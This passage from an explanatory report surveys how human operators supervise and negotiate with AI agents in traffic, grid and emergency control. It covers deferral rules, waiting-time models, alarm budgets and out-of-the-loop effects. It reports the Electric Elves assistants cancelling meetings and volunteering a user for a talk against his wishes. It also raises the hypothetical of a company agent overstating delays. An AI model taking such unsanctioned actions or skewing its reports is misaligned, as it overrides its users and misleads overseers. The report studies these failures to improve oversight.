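Approval means accepting or rejecting a single proposal, as an engineer in Boston does with a timing change from Green Light. It works well if the proposal is good, but someone who can only say yes or no has to take the software's version of the problem as given.

Agents can also negotiate with each other without involving people. *Effects of Social Interactions in Self-Organising Railway Traffic Management* (2026) describes trains from competing companies that negotiate compatible paths without revealing commercial data to a central controller. A central step then combines the trains' choices and resolves any remaining conflicts. In CORDIS's *Sharing the task for maximum efficiency*, simulated aircraft resolved every conflict in light traffic, even after researchers added 20% more. All the aircraft cooperated, and controllers and pilots had not yet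 taken part. A city may well need such negotiation between its bus and ambulance software, but it would not include the one person on Canal Street who knows about the flooded junction.

People disagree about whether software with no interests of its own can negotiate. One view is that it can't, because a negotiator has something to gain or lose, can trade one thing for another, and can walk away. The signal-control agent gains nothing from a shorter queue. When the operator adds a constraint, the agent solves a new mathematical problem, and it seems odd to call the result a concession. On this view, only people negotiate, and they sometimes use software to work out the consequences.

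The other answer is based on what the parties do. The bus company chose the bus-priority agent's objective, and the agent will press for a long green as steadily as the company's own staff would. Researchers on multi-agent systems have long used the word "negotiation" for cooperative agents as well as selfish ones, because both have to agree on who does what. Language models can also take on interests through instructions. In *PieArena* (2026), students bargained with language-model agents in a classroom exercise, with the student always selling and the agent always buying. Of the 89 completed sessions, 92.1% ended in a deal. The agents had no stake in the purchase beyond their instructions, but this evidently did not prevent agreement. The deal rate does not show whether the deals were good, and students in a classroom are in a very different situation from operators on shift.

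The second answer is more useful in a control room because it leads operators to ask whose objective an agent pursues. Figures from the city's own planning software may be mistaken, but figures from a bus company's agent may also be skewed in the company's favor. The company could configure its agent to overstate delays or to conceal a plan that the company would accept. A city that lets such agents negotiate should recompute their figures with a model that none of the parties controls.

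### GridOptions and the three TenneT designs

The most detailed designs for this kind of exchange come from TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. Its GridOptions tool checks for lines that may overload up to 24 hours ahead. It searches for plans that do well on several objectives and differ from one another, then shows operators the evidence for and against each. The plans typically change how lines connect inside a substation, which redirects the flow of power.

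The deployed tool still works one way, so the operator cannot send back a constraint and get a revised plan. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), two of whom work at TenneT, describe how a two-way version might work. They held two sessions in TenneT's control room, where senior and regional operators thought aloud as they made decisions. The operators had plenty of time but poor forecasts a day ahead, and good forecasts but little time close to real time. Koster and colleagues therefore designed a separate pattern of collaboration for each of three timeframes.

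They drew the patterns with the Joint Control Framework, a method that Lundberg and Johansson published in 2021 for describing work that people and machines share. It puts each perception, decision and action on a timeline, and records who does it and at which of six levels of abstraction:

1. **Physical:** the state of lines, transformers and breakers.
2. **Implementation:** a specific sequence of actions, with its practical limits.
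3. **Generic:** a type of plan that operators can adapt and reuse.
4. **Values:** measures such as safety, efficiency and workload, and the trade-offs between them.
5. **Goals:** aims such as having a backup plan for later trouble.
6. **Frames:** the kind of situation the operator is in, such as congestion or maintenance.

*Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, a design for air traffic management, uses the same framework, mainly because the framework can represent timing. A correct message can still reach an operator at a bad moment or at the wrong level. For example, an alert about one breaker is little help to an operator deciding whether the whole day's plan still works.

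The patterns also depend on a standard grid test. An N−1 study checks whether the grid would stay within its limits if any single element, such as a line, failed. An N−2 study checks the same for the failure of two elements.

Real-time repair begins when an element fails. The AI detects the outage and a severe breach of safety limits, and alerts the operator, who decides to act at once. The operator looks at the plans from earlier N−1 studies and asks for a quick N−2 check with the latest data. To speed this up, the operator limits the search to one region and five minutes. The AI computes remedies and shows their trade-offs, and the operator chooses one. There may be time for another round, but the aim is a single plan that restores safe operation.

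In the intraday pattern, the AI forecasts congestion some hours ahead, and the operator decides to prepare a staggered plan, a series of actions that build on each other as conditions change. The operator reviews the existing results and notices that the effective strategies often share the same configuration of one substation. The operator fixes that configuration and asks for the best configuration of a second substation. The AI recommends one, but some congestion remains, so the operator fixes both substations and requests another search to address the rest. After adopting the resulting set of plans, the operator tells the system to repeat the studies on each new forecast and to raise an alert when conditions exceed the plans' limits. Throughout, the operator fixes the parts already settled and judges how much complexity to accept for less congestion, while the AI computes the best additions.

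In day-ahead exploration, the operator and the AI plan for several differing forecasts. The AI shows four forecasts, all with congestion but in different places and of different severity. The operator selects two that differ in important ways and asks for an N−1 study of each. The two studies give different solutions, so the operator has the AI test the strategies for each forecast against the other. Some strategies help in both cases. The operator constrains the configuration accordingly and asks the AI to compute further actions. Because the plan is robust and there is still time, the operator waits to act and monitors how well the plan would still work. In this pattern, the operator mainly contributes by choosing which forecasts the search should cover.

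Koster and colleagues drew these design patterns from two control-room sessions and present them as a first step. They do not report a trial in which operators using the patterns decided faster or better. The interface is a prototype design based on GridOptions. One drawback is that repeated requests produce so many results that the prototype needs a separate panel to track them.

*Guided Exploration of Iterative Schedule Modifications* (2026) describes software that helps planners revise the schedules of traction units, the vehicles that pull or power trains. The software groups possible changes, ranks them by a main measure and adds context before the planner commits to one. Two experts used it with real operational data for one group of units. The developers say this was not a formal user study and plan a broader evaluation before planners use the tool in daily work.

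The railway tool looks only one step ahead, so a planner who always takes the best next change may miss a better schedule that starts with a less attractive change. TenneT's intraday pattern could have the same weakness, because once the operator fixes the first substation's configuration, the AI no longer considers plans with a different one. Occasionally releasing an earlier constraint and searching again would guard against this, if there is time.

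### A cap on the ambulance's delay

The Canal Street example shows how a constraint can help. Suppose the city has a planning tool that uses the three agents' data to search for joint signal plans. It first returns plans A and B. All the figures are invented. The bus and car columns give total delay, so they cannot be compared with the averages in the earlier table.

| Plan | Ambulance delay | Bus delay, passenger-minutes | Car delay, vehicle-hours |
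|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 min | 600 | 50 |
| B | 1 min | 900 | 80 |
| D, found after the operator's cap | 1.5 min | 700 | 60 |

The operator considers a four-minute delay too long for the ambulance and caps it at two. Under simple approval, the operator would have rejected A and accepted B. Instead, the tool searches again within the cap and returns D. Compared with B, plan D delays the ambulance by another 30 seconds but saves 200 passenger-minutes on the buses and 20 vehicle-hours for cars. Traffic has not changed between the two searches, so D was already possible during the first, but the tool found it only when the cap narrowed the search to a smaller range of plans.

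The cap does not settle whether D is better than B. That depends on how much a minute of the ambulance's time is worth, which can be written as a weight, *w*. For simplicity, let a minute of delay to one bus passenger count the same as a minute of delay to one car. Converting vehicle-hours into minutes gives each plan a total cost:

- A: 4*w* + 600 + 3,000 = 4*w* + 3,600
- B: *w* + 900 + 4,800 = *w* + 5,700
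- D: 1.5*w* + 700 + 3,600 = 1.5*w* + 4,300

D is better than A if *w* is above 280, and better than B if *w* is below 2,800. Someone who thinks a minute of the ambulance's time is worth 1,000 minutes of other people's should therefore choose D, while someone who puts it at 5,000, perhaps because the patient is in cardiac arrest, should choose B. No search can determine *w*, and it isn't obvious that the traffic operator should set it, since the ambulance service knows the patient's condition and the council may already have set a rule. The two-minute cap was also a value judgement, although it looks like a technical setting.

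The water company's phone call also matters, because none of the three plans allows for a lane closure at the third junction, and D may fail if the lane closes. The operator should tell the tool about the possible closure and the cap in one request. Two minutes remain after the call, so if a search takes 30 seconds and reading the results takes another 30 (again, invented figures), there is time for two rounds at most. TenneT's real-time pattern has a five-minute limit, so it could take longer than the whole decision.

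### Plays: agreeing in advance

Operators and agents can save time by doing most of their negotiating beforehand. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, borrow the idea of a sports team's playbook. A coach calls a play by name, and the players, who have all learned it, work out the details on the field. A play for automated agents likewise specifies a goal, an outline plan and limits on what the agents may do.

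The supervisor and the agents need to share a hierarchical task model. On Canal Street, a play (a plan written in advance) named "ambulance corridor" might divide into clearing the queue ahead, holding the lights green, and helping the buses recover afterwards. An operator in a hurry could call the whole play and name only the street and the vehicle. With more time, the operator could go down a level and specify which junctions hold their greens and for how long. The city would have set the cap on ambulance delay and the minimum pedestrian crossing times when it wrote the play, probably without time pressure and with the bus company present.

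The operator starts a play by choosing it, which is management by consent. The agents then carry out its steps without asking again, which could cause harm if circumstances differ from those the play's writers expected. For example, "Ambulance corridor" would send traffic through the third junction even if it was flooded, unless the operator could change that step when calling the play. Having too many plays would bring back the original problem, because the operator would have to search through them under pressure.

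Miller and Parasuraman support their claim that people can delegate to machines at several levels of detail with a prototype they built for planning the missions of uninhabited aircraft and a scenario of its use. Neither can show how operators would cope with plays on a busy evening in a traffic centre.

### Payoff matrices and sequential games

In *Game Theory-based Human-Assistant Agent Interaction Model*, Razakatiana, Kolski and colleagues (2020) try to calculate when people and agents should cooperate. They consider two human operators and an assistant agent who regulate traffic through intersections. Each can cooperate or not, which gives eight combinations. In every observation cycle, the software recalculates a payoff matrix showing how good each combination would be for each participant. The agent then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which no participant would do better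 by changing only their own choice.

A smaller invented matrix, with one operator and one assistant, shows how this works. The operator's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Assistant helps | Assistant stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator shares the task** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Operator works alone** | 2, 0 | 3, 2 |

The operator can share the task with a helpful assistant, or work alone while the assistant stays out. Both arrangements are equilibria because either side would lose by changing course alone. Sharing is better for both, but the equilibrium rule doesn't determine which one they will reach. If the assistant helps while the operator is trying to work alone, it interrupts the operator, and the payoffs are 2 and 0. Asking the operator a simple question might resolve this more reliably than using the payoff matrix.

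The software also estimates the operator's payoffs. An operator may have reasons to refuse help that no sensor picks up, such as a phone call about a flooded road. Razakatiana and colleagues tested the method's feasibility in a simulated control task with two human operators and one assistant. The study could show that the method runs, but it was too small to establish that operators make better decisions with it.

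The order of moves matters in *Sequential Game Model for Urban Emergency Human–Machine Collaborative Decision-Making* (2025). The paper adapts an economic model of two competing firms, one of which acts first. The human leads by choosing an amount of decision-making, *q*ₕ, and the machine observes this and chooses its own amount, *q*ₘ. With *s* for the size of the decision space and *c*ₕ and *c*ₘ for each side's cost per decision, the best choices are:

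- *q*ₕ = (*s* + *c*ₘ − 2*c*ₕ) / 2
- *q*ₘ = (*s* − *q*ₕ − *c*ₘ) / 2

If *s* = 10 and each side has a cost of 2 (invented values), the human makes 4 units of decisions and the machine makes 2. If better software lowers the machine's cost to 1, the human makes 3.5 units and the machine makes 2.75.

The full model has two earlier stages, in which the human and the machine decide whether to cooperate and how much to invest in technology. Investment by one side also lowers the other's costs, and the size of this effect is called the spillover. The paper finds that both sides choose to cooperate only when the spillover is fairly low. It also warns that cooperation may make human experience less important in emergency management.

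The model offers little guidance for an actual emergency. It treats decisions as interchangeable units, but an operator chooses between specific plans, each with its own consequences. In the model, people may accept or reject the machine's suggestions, but there is no separate variable for ethics or accountability. The machine also maximises a benefit of its own, which presupposes that a machine can have interests. The evidence consists of equations and numerical examples, with no human participants. The warning about human experience is plausible, but supporting it would require observations of real emergency staff.

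### Agents that negotiate under a human director

A city could also have its agents negotiate under a person's direction. CORDIS reports that AI4REALNET has developed systems in which agents negotiate cooperatively under human supervision, and has defined the role of a human "director". CORDIS gives little detail about what the director does and reports no test of this arrangement with people.

*Iterative Negotiation and Oversight* (2025), a study of decentralised air traffic management, gives a clearer idea of how such a system could work, although its overseer is software. Each round has four steps:

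1. Each agent proposes options, taking account of a "coordination factor" that the overseer has broadcast to all of them.
2. The agents negotiate over the options and can trade secondary assets, subject to a form of tax.
3. The overseer calculates where the outcome falls short of what the whole system needs.
4. It updates the coordination factor, and the agents propose again.

The overseer changes the conditions under which the agents propose plans, but does not pick the plan itself. On Canal Street, a human director might define any ambulance delay above two minutes as a shortfall. If the first round produced plan A, the overseer would adjust the factor to favour the ambulance, and the agents would try again. The director would make the value judgement without having to read every offer.

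*OrchVis* (2025) places an orchestrating agent between the person and the other agents. The orchestrator supervises those agents and summarizes their activity, while the person decides on strategy. The paper argues that people should lead from a higher level, unlike in designs that treat the human as one more agent. It cites user studies in which people preferred working through an orchestrator to handling several agents directly, though this preference does not show that their decisions improved.

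A summary can also leave out the detail the decision depends on. If the orchestrator reported only that "all agents accept plan D", the operator might not realise that the plan needed every lane at the third junction. A director would need to see the assumptions behind an agreement as well as its expected results, particularly when the agents reach it quickly.

### Revising a plan in conversation

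Language models let an operator state a constraint in ordinary words. Han and colleagues list several traffic agents, including TrafficGPT and TP-GPT, that use language models to retrieve and analyse traffic data, support decisions interactively and write reports. In *Mediators*, Gao (2025) built an interactive table-top game about urban development in which people can play alongside agents that negotiate in natural language. A traffic operator has only minutes to decide, but planners and residents could use the game to explore a dispute over months.

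*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes how a conversation could produce a technical plan for a transmission grid. A language model would turn the user's request into a series of study steps and run them with existing simulation programs. It would reach these programs through MCP servers, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. The system would keep the results of earlier steps, so that a user could change one constraint without starting again. It would also record what it did and let experts validate the results. This is a vision for future software, but it is sensible to have the language model interpret the request and leave the power flow calculations to established programs.

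Planning through conversation has some weaknesses. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, surveyed agents in power systems, autonomous vehicles and robotics, high-performance computing, and communication networks. They report that errors can accumulate as an agent repeats its cycle of observing, reasoning and acting, and that small errors in one agent's output spread as other agents use it. They found inadequate human oversight of agents in all four fields.

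A misunderstanding on Canal Street could spread from one step to the next. Suppose the operator types that the ambulance must get through "in under two minutes", meaning two minutes of delay. The language model interprets this as two minutes of total travel time and passes the stricter limit to the planning tool. The tool rejects D and returns something close to B, and the bus agent starts to reroute its vehicles to match. Every later step follows correctly from the wrong limit, and the written summary looks fine, so the mistake is hard to notice. The software could help the operator catch it by showing the exact limits before each search, such as "ambulance delay: at most 2 min; third junction: one lane". Reading them would take a few seconds of the three minutes.

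Operators also need to check agents' explanations. Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish explanations that give testable evidence of why an agent acted from accounts that rationalise the outcome afterwards. If a language model's explanation for recommending plan D was that it "puts the ambulance first", the operator could see from the table that this was wrong, since B gets the ambulance through 30 seconds sooner. A better explanation would be that D delays buses and cars less than B while keeping the ambulance within the cap. The operator could test that by tightening the cap to one minute and running the search again, which should rule D out.

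## When control should pass to the operator and back

Negotiation only works if the operator is free to take part. If the operator on Canal Street is still on the phone, the agents could keep waiting, as under management by consent, or act alone, as under management by exception. They could also wait for a limited time or find a way to postpone the decision.

An agent has adjustable autonomy if the share of decisions it makes alone can change while the service is running. Each change is a transfer of control, in which a decision passes from the agent to the operator or back. In a mixed-initiative arrangement, either the agent or the operator may start, redirect or hand over a task. For example, the signal agent could ask the operator for help with the third junction, or the operator could take over that junction without being asked.

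In an experiment, large teams of search robots did better when the supervisor and the robots set the level of autonomy jointly than when either set it alone. Joint control seemed to need robots that could usually make progress without waiting for a person, and an interface that let the supervisor quickly understand and change what several robots were doing.

### Why a five-minute time limit failed

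The most detailed model of when to transfer control comes from research on office software. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the Electric Elves, software assistants that a research group at the University of Southern California used. Each person's assistant could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for a presentation or order lunch. Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings.

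Their hardest regular decision was whether a user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew best but might not answer, and colleagues could be left waiting in the meantime.

The first version learned from each user's past choices which action to take and when to ask. If it asked, it waited indefinitely, and colleagues wasted their time. The researchers then added a limit, so that an assistant acted alone after five minutes without an answer. Performance improved, but the system still made some serious mistakes:

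- One assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- A third delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's assistant volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give.

Under the time limit, the agent acted if the human didn't reply, however harmful a mistake would be. Scerri and colleagues replaced the limit with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence that sets who may decide, for how long, and what happens if they don't. They write "ask the human, wait five minutes, then act" as H(5)A. A strategy can also allow more time for a decision by changing the team's arrangements, such as moving a meeting back 15 minutes. On Canal Street, the bus company could hold its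 diverted buses at the previous stop for two minutes, which would give the operator longer to decide about the buses but not about the ambulance.

The model compares strategies by combining the quality of each party's decision, the chance of an answer over time, the harm from waiting, and the harm and benefit of a postponement. Users took about five minutes to answer at their desks and an hour on a handheld device. With these and other estimates, the model gave the following expected values, where higher is better.

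| Meeting and user's location | Act alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then act | Ask, postpone, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The losses are enormous because the model's penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so the ranking of the strategies matters more than the size of the gaps between them. Postponing helps very slightly when the user is in the office, but when the user is away it mostly adds to the penalty, because an answer remains unlikely even with more time.

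In daily use, the new assistants did not repeat any of the four mistakes. Their remaining errors were typically small, such as asking a user a few minutes too early. Some users began arriving a minute or two early so that their assistant would not decide they were late and delay the meeting. The system was deployed among its own developers and colleagues, without a control group, and a badly timed meeting does far less harm than a badly timed signal plan. The mistakes are still a useful warning for anyone planning to give an operator a fixed time to object.

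### How long an agent should wait

A simplified version of the model gives a rule for how long an agent should wait for the operator. Suppose the agent asks the operator, waits until time *T*, and then acts alone if the operator has not answered. Let *H* be the value of the operator's decision, *A* the value of the agent's decision, and *w*(*t*) the value lost by waiting for time *t*. If the operator answers at a constant rate *r*, answer times follow an exponential distribution, and the chance of an answer in the next minute does not depend on how long the agent has waited.

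The expected value of this strategy is:

*V*(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ *r*e^(−*rt*) [*H* − *w*(*t*)] d*t* + e^(−*rT*) [*A* − *w*(*T*)]

The integral covers the cases in which the operator answers in time, and the last term covers those in which the agent has to act. Differentiating with respect to *T* gives:

*V*′(*T*) = e^(−*rT*) [*r*(*H* − *A*) − *w*′(*T*)]

Here *w*′(*T*) is the marginal cost of waiting, or what a little more waiting costs at time *T*. The other term in the brackets, *r*(*H* − *A*), is what a little more waiting can be expected to gain, since the operator answers at rate *r* and each answer improves the decision by *H* − *A*. If the marginal cost rises over time, the agent should stop waiting when the two are equal:

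*r*(*H* − *A*) = *w*′(*T*)

If the marginal cost exceeds the expected gain at the start, the agent should act at once. If the marginal cost never rises, the comparison never changes, so the agent should either act at once or wait indefinitely. Scerri and colleagues reach the same conclusion for their fuller model.

With invented numbers, let *H* − *A* = 0.3 and *w*(*t*) = 0.02*t*², with time in minutes. Then *w*′(*t*) = 0.04*t*, and the rule gives *T* = 7.5*r*. For an operator who answers after two minutes on average, *r* = 0.5 per minute, so the agent should wait up to 3.75 minutes. For a busier operator who answers after ten minutes on average, *r* = 0.1 per minute, and the agent should wait only up to 0.75 minutes.

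The agent should wait less time for the busy operator, even though that operator needs longer to answer, because each minute of waiting does the same harm in both cases but is much less likely to bring an answer from the busy operator. The first operator answers within the limit 85% of the time, and the busy operator only 7%. Compared with acting at once, asking gains about 0.16 with the first operator and 0.01 with the busy one. If the interruption itself reduces the benefit by 0.02 (also invented), the agent should not ask the busy operator at all. Several agents asking at once would lower *r* further, because their requests would queue.

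Assuming a constant *r* is convenient but probably too optimistic for a control room. If the operator has not answered after a minute, they are more likely to be on the phone or dealing with something else, so the agent should use a lower rate for the next minute and give up sooner.

A fixed deadline may also shorten the operator's time to decide. On Canal Street, the first operator's limit of 3.75 minutes would run until 17:14:45, but a plan for the ambulance has to start by 17:14, so the agent can wait only three minutes. If it then starts a plan and the operator chooses a different one at 17:15, the city needs a rule for whether the late answer replaces the plan already running. The screen should also show when the operator's turn to decide has ended.

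### Decisions an agent may not make alone

The waiting rule assumes that the agent is allowed to act and that *A* is a fair estimate of how well it will do. Some actions, such as cutting pedestrian crossing times below the safe minimum, are off limits however long the operator takes to answer. An average can also hide a small chance of disaster, and an estimate from ordinary days may be worthless when a junction is flooding.

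Users of the Electric Elves wanted limits of this kind, so Scerri and colleagues let them forbid particular actions and situations. Some barred their assistants from moving meetings to lunchtime. A user could also forbid the assistant to act without permission in the last five minutes before a meeting. The planning software then avoided earlier steps that might lead to a forbidden situation. The same precaution would help in a city. An agent that is not allowed to reopen a closed road should not send buses towards it and rely on an operator to reopen it in time.

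An agent that is barred from acting alone still needs a fallback in case nobody answers. A Waymo car can stay stopped and a signal controller can keep its current plan, but either choice can sometimes cause harm, as when a stopped car blocks an ambulance. It would be sensible to choose the fallback in advance and to name a second person to ask, such as the shift supervisor.

The same questions arise for newer agents that use language models and external software tools. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes using transfer-of-control models to decide when these agents should act, ask for information, seek authorisation or return control. The models would have to account for uncertain tool results, irreversible actions and unavailable people. The paper also argues that an agent's growing autonomy should not override the limits its user has chosen. These are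 research proposals, and the hard part will be estimating *H*, *A* and *r* for a new agent with little history.

### Learning when to defer

Learning to defer uses data to estimate which decisions an agent should pass to a person. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced the approach under that name in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), and Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag developed it in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). The software learns from past cases that record the facts, the person's decision and the correct answer. It should defer a new case if the person's chance of being right, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than its own. Otherwise, it should decide the case itself.

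This differs from asking whenever the agent is unsure, as the following invented figures for a signal agent show.

| Situation | Agent is right | Operator is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening peak | 90% | 92% |
| Roadworks | 60% | 85% |
| Faulty sensor at night | 55% | 50% |

Suppose the agent should ask the operator only when the operator is more likely to decide correctly by over five percentage points. The agent should then defer only during roadworks. In the evening peak, the operator is slightly better, but not by enough. With a faulty sensor at night, the agent is very unsure, but the operator is likely to do even worse. A rule to ask whenever the agent's confidence falls below 70% would wrongly hand the night case to the operator too.

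A city would find the training data hard to collect. It would need to record what operators decided in many comparable cases and then establish what the right decision was, which is often impossible because only one signal plan ran. The experiments in both papers relied heavily on simulated experts. The basic method also assumes that the person answers immediately and equally well at any hour. The first version of the Electric Elves had similarly learned when its users wanted to be asked, and it failed because it had no sensible plan for users who did not reply. A city would need to combine learning to defer with a limit on how long the system waits for an answer.

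### A budget for alarms

An agent can ask the operator for help too often even if each request is reasonable on its own. In the power-grid competition described in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), an agent runs a simulated electricity network and can raise an alarm when it expects trouble that needs a person. Each alarm uses up part of the agent's "attention budget", which limits how often it can raise one.

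Each alarm uses one unit of the agent's budget. The budget recovers by 1.5 units a day when the agent raises no alarms, up to a maximum of three units. An agent with a full budget can therefore raise about three alarms in quick succession, but must then wait roughly 16 hours before raising another.

An alarm counts only if it comes between 60 and 10 minutes before a blackout. With less than ten minutes left, an operator would have no time to study the problem. If alarms more than an hour ahead counted, an agent could give vague warnings of trouble later in the day.

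Besides its immediate downside, each alarm uses up part of a capped budget that the agent may need later for a worse problem. A well-designed agent should therefore become more selective as its budget runs low. The waiting rule includes no such adjustment because it covers only one decision at a time.

The budget stands in for an operator's attention but does not measure it. It recovers at the same rate on a quiet night as during a storm, when operators have less to spare but alarms are more likely to be justified. A city would also have to decide how several agents share a budget. If the ambulance, bus and signal agents on Canal Street each had three units, one operator could receive nine alarms in a few minutes without any agent exceeding its limit.

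### When human input lowered the results

The model behind the Electric Elves treated any answer from a user as correct. Experiments with DEFACTO, a disaster-response simulator, showed that this can be risky when one person directs a whole team. In *The Future of Disaster Response* (2005), Schurr, Marecki and colleagues asked three volunteers to help software-controlled fire engines save buildings in a simulated city. They do not report whether any volunteer had firefighting experience.

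The experiments compared four ways of assigning engines to fires:

- **Agents only:** the software made every assignment.
- **Human only:** every assignment went to the volunteer.
- **Agent, then human:** each agent passed on the tasks that it could not perform immediately.
- **Team, then human:** a task went to the volunteer only after the whole team of agents had failed to assign it.

Each volunteer tried the three arrangements that involved a person, using 4, 6 and 10 fire engines, and did three runs of each combination. Including training, the 27 runs of 15 minutes took each person about nine hours. Every run started with the same fires and building damage.

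With four engines, the agents alone saved 50 buildings, and the arrangements that included a person tended to save more. With ten engines, the agents alone did better than every arrangement that included a person for two of the three volunteers. When sharing the work with the agents, two volunteers saved fewer buildings with six engines than with four, although their results recovered with ten. The agents alone improved each time the team grew.

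Schurr and colleagues suggest that a person makes better strategic choices but is slower and can direct only some of a large team, while unattended fires spread. Their model fits the general pattern, but they could not explain the drop at six engines. With three volunteers and three runs for each result, the drop may be partly chance. *The DEFACTO System* (2005), their report on using the simulator to train fire commanders, calls the experiments preliminary. The results show that adding a person to a team of agents can make the team perform worse, but not how often this would happen with trained dispatchers.

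One response is to let agents question a human decision before carrying it out. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) presents a method that weighs the likely benefit of resolving a disagreement against the time left before a deadline. In one example, a person who has control should make the decision if more than 3.6 seconds remain and otherwise hand it to the faster agents. If there is too little time to resolve a disagreement about a human decision, the agents carry out the human's decision.

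In DEFACTO tests with six fire engines and a simulated human, averaged over 50 runs, the method saved more buildings than always accepting or always rejecting the human's decision. The advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to resolve, because fewer ended before the fires spread. How much an objection is worth depends largely on the experiment's assumption that half of the agents' objections were useful. Real operators might stop listening to an agent that was wrong half the time.

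On Canal Street, an agent that warned against the operator's choice would need to give the reason in a few words, such as "plan D needs both lanes at junction three". A general warning that the plan was poor would take time without helping the operator decide.

### What it costs to take control back

All these methods treat the operator as ready to decide when the request arrives. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why operators often are not. She wrote mainly about industrial plants and aircraft, where designers had automated the routine work and left operators to monitor the system and take over when it failed.

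Bainbridge pointed out that people are poorly suited to monitoring automation and taking over when needed. Manual skills fade without practice, yet operators have to take over when conditions are abnormal and the work demands more skill than usual. People also find it hard to keep watching for rare events for as long as half an hour. When something goes wrong, they need time to work out what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its current state. Researchers now call the resulting loss of performance an out-of-the-loop effect.

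Adding this delay to the waiting rule can make asking the operator worse than acting at once. Suppose the operator who answers at a rate of 0.5 per minute first needs two minutes to understand the situation. With the same invented costs as before, the best waiting limit is still 3.75 minutes if the agent asks at all. But because the agent must now wait two minutes before any answer can come, asking goes from 0.16 better than acting at once to about 0.03 worse.

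One remedy is to alert the operator before the decision is due, so that they have time to understand the situation while a delay still does little harm. This is also a good reason for the power-grid competition to reject alarms in the last ten minutes. Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. A traffic centre could do either. For example, an operator could run a few junctions manually on a quiet afternoon.

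She based her paper on experience and earlier research, but later experiments have tested parts of it. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. Automation counted as greater if the software did more within a stage of the work or took over later stages, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the information.

The researchers calculated a rank correlation between each outcome and the degree of automation. A value of +1 means the outcome consistently rose as automation increased, and −1 means it consistently fell.

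| Outcome | Experiments | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to help in routine operation but hurt after a failure. The other three results were statistically significant, but the fall in workload narrowly missed the usual threshold. The correlations measure how consistent each trend was, not how large, so a city could not use them to estimate how many extra minutes an operator would need after a failure.

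The researchers suggest that the risk rises most when software moves from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with routine performance was +0.68, and the correlation with manual performance after a failure was −0.90. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure. The suggestion is plausible, since a person who still chooses the action has a reason to keep up with what is happening, but it needs more evidence before a city relies on it to decide which stage to automate.

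Most participants were students, and only three of the 18 experiments used experts. David Kaber, whose own experiments were part of the meta-analysis, has questioned how useful the trade-off is for designing real systems. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) replies that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can address some of these concerns. Wickens helped conduct the meta-analysis, so he has a stake in the debate.

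Other critics object to the whole approach, arguing that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can predict from experiments on simpler tasks. This is a fair objection to applying the correlations directly to a control room, where several trained people may share the work and alarms provide some warning. But it does not show that operators in complex systems take over well. Bainbridge's argument about lost practice seems to apply to them too, and a city could test it by switching off an agent in a simulator and timing how quickly its own operators take over.

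Research on driving offers a partial comparison, because the driver of an automated car may also have to take over suddenly. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier studies, found that drivers who did other tasks while the car was driving had lower situation awareness than manual drivers. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, described earlier findings on partial automation as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on, and some found that workload was about the same as in manual driving.

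Operators in a traffic centre are more like the drivers who do other tasks, because they have other work to do while agents run the signals. They may therefore know little about a junction when an agent hands it over. Unlike a driver, who can look up and see the road ahead, an operator may first have to find the right camera.

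## How many agents one operator can serve

The waiting rule treated the operator's answering rate as fixed, but that rate falls as more agents compete for the operator's attention. A city or robotaxi company therefore has to decide how many agents to assign to each operator, and whether the operator can still handle them when many need help at once.

### Neglect time and fan-out

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), based their estimate on two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long an agent performs acceptably without human attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again. While one agent runs unattended, the operator can serve others. The number of agents one person can handle, called fan-out, is therefore:

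fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Suppose, with invented figures, that each agent runs well for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention. The operator can serve nine other agents during those nine minutes, for a total of ten. This leaves the operator no spare time, and it works only if each agent needs help just as the operator finishes with the previous one.

Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise automated vehicles, and her colleagues added waiting time (WT) to the formula:

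fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

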